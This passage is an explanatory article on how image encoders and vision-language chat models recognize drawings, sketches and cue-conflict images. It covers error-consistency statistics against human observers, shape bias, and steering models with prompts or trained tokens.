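Size alone doesn't explain the progress. EVA-CLIP has about nine times as many parameters as the largest Perception Encoder but does slightly worse on both kinds of drawing. The small SigLIP 2 model is only two points better than the original CLIP on ImageNet photographs, yet almost nine points better on sketches.

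Bolya and colleagues also tested how much the training recipe matters by training a series of models on the same 2.3 billion images. Larger batches, a different optimizer, a higher final resolution and two changes to the network together added about 2 points on ImageNet and about 5 on an average of six test sets, which include ImageNet and both sets of drawings. Most of the larger gain probably reflects the usual trend, in which the average rises faster than ImageNet accuracy as models improve, rather than added robustness. Going from the small to the medium Perception Encoder adds 5.1 points on ImageNet and 10.7 on the same average, which is nearly the same ratio.

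The scores change when the encoder gets a classifier trained on ImageNet's labeled photographs. *DINOv3* (2025) makes this comparison, with the encoders themselves left unchanged:

| Encoder with a trained linear classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% |
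| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% |

Perception Encoder gains about 4 points on photographs and loses 4 to 5 points on both sets of drawings. SigLIP 2 shows the same pattern. Radford and colleagues saw this trade-off in the original CLIP, and it persists after five years of better encoders. Comparing two published scores on drawings therefore requires knowing which kind of test produced each.

DINOv3 learned from images without captions or labels, and still comes within about a point of the two encoders that learned from text. This is further evidence that a model doesn't need language to recognize drawings well. Models trained with labels can also do well. ViT-22B, a supervised Google model from 2023 with 22 billion parameters, got 94.3% on ImageNet-R under a slightly different procedure.

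These tables compare models only with other models. Human accuracy on all 1,000 classes would be hard to interpret anyway, because many are dog breeds that most people can't tell apart even in photographs.

### The same accuracy with different mistakes

In the 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people recognized silhouettes and edge drawings far more accurately than networks did. Three years later, Geirhos and other colleagues described the results of a new comparison as "partial success" in closing the gap between human and machine vision. Accuracy can't show how much of the gap is left, since two observers who each get 80% right may get entirely different pictures wrong.

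*Error consistency* measures whether they fail on the same ones. It counts how often both observers are right or both are wrong, then subtracts the agreement their accuracies alone would produce. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

and with c_obs as the observed agreement, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

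Suppose a person and a model each recognize 80 of 100 silhouettes. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 64 + 4 = 68 pictures. The result depends on how many of their mistakes coincide:

| Both wrong | Both right | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 84% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 1 |

The measure doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If the person calls a bear a dog and the model calls it a chair, they still count as agreeing.

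*LAION-C* (2025) introduces a test set for models trained on web-scale data. It reports consistency values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models compared with people, and concludes that behavioral differences between them are still large. But each participant saw a different set of images, so each image has only one human answer. The data therefore can't show how consistent two people would be with each other, and without that figure it is hard to tell how low 0.45 is.

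A comparison with monkeys shows why such a ceiling matters. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found an average κ of 0.13 between image networks and monkeys' brain activity. The value between two monkeys was only 0.22, so 0.13 is not as low as it seems.

According to the same paper, differences in accuracy explain part of the low consistency that earlier work found between people and models. For example, if a person recognizes 95 of 100 pictures and a model recognizes 60, they can agree on at most 65, which happens when the model fails on every picture the person fails on. They would be expected to agree on 59 by chance, so κ can't exceed 0.15. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes a proposal to separate κ from accuracy by rescaling it between its lowest and highest possible values.

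Small test sets also make κ imprecise. If a person and a model each classified 80% of the 160 silhouettes from 2018 correctly, a measured κ of 0.50 would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.18, too wide to rank two models with values of 0.4 and 0.5.

### Chat models on cue-conflict images

Many people now use image classifiers as part of a chat model, which joins an image encoder to a language model and answers questions about pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested such models on the cue-conflict images from 2018. In one task, the model chose from a lettered list of the 16 categories. In the other, it wrote a short description, which software matched to a category.

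| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 22% |
| CLIP, large version, zero-shot | about 60% |
| Chat models, lettered list | 53% to 74% |

Among chat models that could do both tasks, shape bias averaged 61.6% with the list and 63.9% with descriptions. This is much closer to CLIP than to people, as expected, since many of them use a CLIP encoder. The language model did make some difference, as the chat models' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below that of their own encoders to 7.4 points above it.

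According to the same study, the only known models with a human level of shape bias were classifiers made from image generators. Better or larger encoders don't necessarily come closer to that level. Tu and colleagues compared two CLIP models trained on the same 80 million images and found a shape bias of 0.54 in the larger model and 0.63 in the smaller one.

Even a shape bias of 96% on the cue-conflict test wouldn't show that a model handles silhouettes as people do. Kim and colleagues ranked categories by how well networks recognized their shapes in cue-conflict images, then compared that ranking with the rankings for edge drawings and silhouettes. It matched the one for edge drawings much better, so the test seems to depend mainly on local contours rather than overall form.

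Doshi and colleagues found another way to raise the shape-bias score without improving the model. They removed the conflicting texture from the background and left the object unchanged. For ordinary networks, this raised the score about as much as training on stylized images did.

### Can a prompt change which cue a model uses?

An ImageNet classifier has to be retrained to use shape, but a chat model can be asked to do so in the prompt. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues told models to identify either the shape or the texture, and also used a language model to search for prompts that worked better. Prompts moved shape bias to as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on how often the answer matched either the shape or the texture. Asking for texture generally changed the answers more than asking for shape, presumably because the models already preferred shape.

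For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the two extremes were 23 points apart. People have a similar range. In the 2018 experiment, their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when the instructions were to name the texture and ignore the shape. The difference is in where the range lies, since the most shape-oriented prompt brought the models only about as far as people who were trying to ignore shape. (The search for better prompts used the test images themselves, so the same prompts might work less well on new ones.)

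These models were from 2024 or earlier. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested newer open-weight models on seven other conflicts. None sets texture against shape. The closest one combines the low frequencies of one photograph (its coarse pattern of light and dark) with the high frequencies of another (its edges and fine detail). A model should name the object in the first photograph if it relies on overall form, and the object in the second if it relies on small contours or texture.

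The researchers collected ten answers for every image, from a total of 54,122 people. People named the low-frequency object 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0%. This was the clearest difference between people and models in the study. Part of the gap could come from how people viewed the pictures, because fine detail is harder to see in a small or distant image, and a model has no viewing distance.

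To steer the models, the researchers searched for the best prompt for each cue, using different object classes for the search and the final test. They then tried a stronger method on two of the four models. They added 32 trained vectors, called steering tokens, to the image encoder's input and left the rest of the model unchanged. The numbers show how often the answer named the object in the given cue:

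| Cue | People | Models, neutral prompt | Models, best prompt for this cue | Models, steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictured object, with another object's name written over it | 67.5% | 57–93% | 97–99% | 99.6% for both |
| The written name | 32.5% | 7–43% | 99–100% | 98% for both |
| Low frequencies | 79.5% | 42–60% | 57–68% | 99% for both |
| High frequencies | 20.5% | 40–58% | 48–67% | 99% and 87% |

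Prompts almost completely controlled whether a model identified the written name or the pictured object. They had much less effect when the two objects appeared at different frequencies. To find out why, the researchers trained linear classifiers to identify both objects from the activity in each layer. These classifiers identified pictured objects and written names almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the frequency conflict never exceeded 72%. A prompt can only help the language model choose among information that the encoder has passed on in a usable form.

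The steering tokens show that this limit isn't fixed. They worked on object classes absent from their training, so the frozen encoder can evidently separate the coarse picture from the fine one when steered. The model's usual preference is therefore a poor guide to what it could recognize. Hermann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about shape in AlexNet and ResNet-50.

Showing the models five solved examples hardly ever got them to follow the pattern in those examples. When the examples all followed the written name, models asked to explain the pattern identified it in 74% to 100% of cases, but chose the written name in only 3% to 35%. When the pattern was based on frequencies, they almost never noticed it.

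In the 2026 study, larger models were easier to steer within Qwen3.5, the only family it tested for this. The earlier study found no such advantage when it compared language models of 13 and 34 billion parameters. Both results are weak evidence about the leading commercial models of late 2026, which are probably far larger than the open models in the 2026 study.

### Are ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch still useful?

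ImageNet-R can no longer separate the best models. Three models in the comparison by Bolya and colleagues score 96.5% or 96.6%, and with 30,000 pictures, the margin of error on such scores is about 0.2 points. If 2% of the labels were wrong, those labels could account for more than half of the best model's mistakes.

ImageNet-Sketch seems to have more room for improvement, but progress there has also stalled. CoCa's 77.6% from 2022 is still the highest score in that comparison. Over the same period, the best score on ObjectNet's photographs rose from 82.7% to 88.2%, so the encoders improved in other ways. Wrong labels and lookalike classes may be holding the sketch scores down, or CoCa may have had unusually suitable training data. Bolya and colleagues think the Google collection it was trained on was probably tuned for ImageNet, which might also help with sketches of ImageNet's classes.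 Relabeling even a few thousand sketches would help decide between these explanations.

The training data also make it hard to take a high score as evidence of robustness to missing cues. Zhang and colleagues trained on 3.5 billion images, of which 1.5 billion are proprietary, and SigLIP 2 learned from a collection that Google hasn't released, so outsiders can't count the drawings in either. Removing renditions from LAION nearly halved CLIP's accuracy on them, so a score of 96% mainly shows that a model can recognize common kinds of drawing, not how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of picture.

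Some newer tests avoid part of this problem by creating pictures that are unlikely to be on the web, such as the frequency conflicts and the visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues. Kim and colleagues instead made the cues clearer, in 6,000 separate pictures of shape and texture. Agreement between people reached 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture (1 would be perfect), well above the levels for the cue-conflict images. This makes it easier to attribute a model's failure to the model rather than to unclear images.

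People may still be furthest ahead of the models on abstract depictions. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues cite tests from 2024 in which the elements of a scene together formed a larger shape, as the houses and trees of a village could form the outline of a cat. People saw these shapes readily, while chat models largely missed them, even when given solved examples. The texture, color and background in such a picture all belong to the village, and only the overall arrangement shows the cat.
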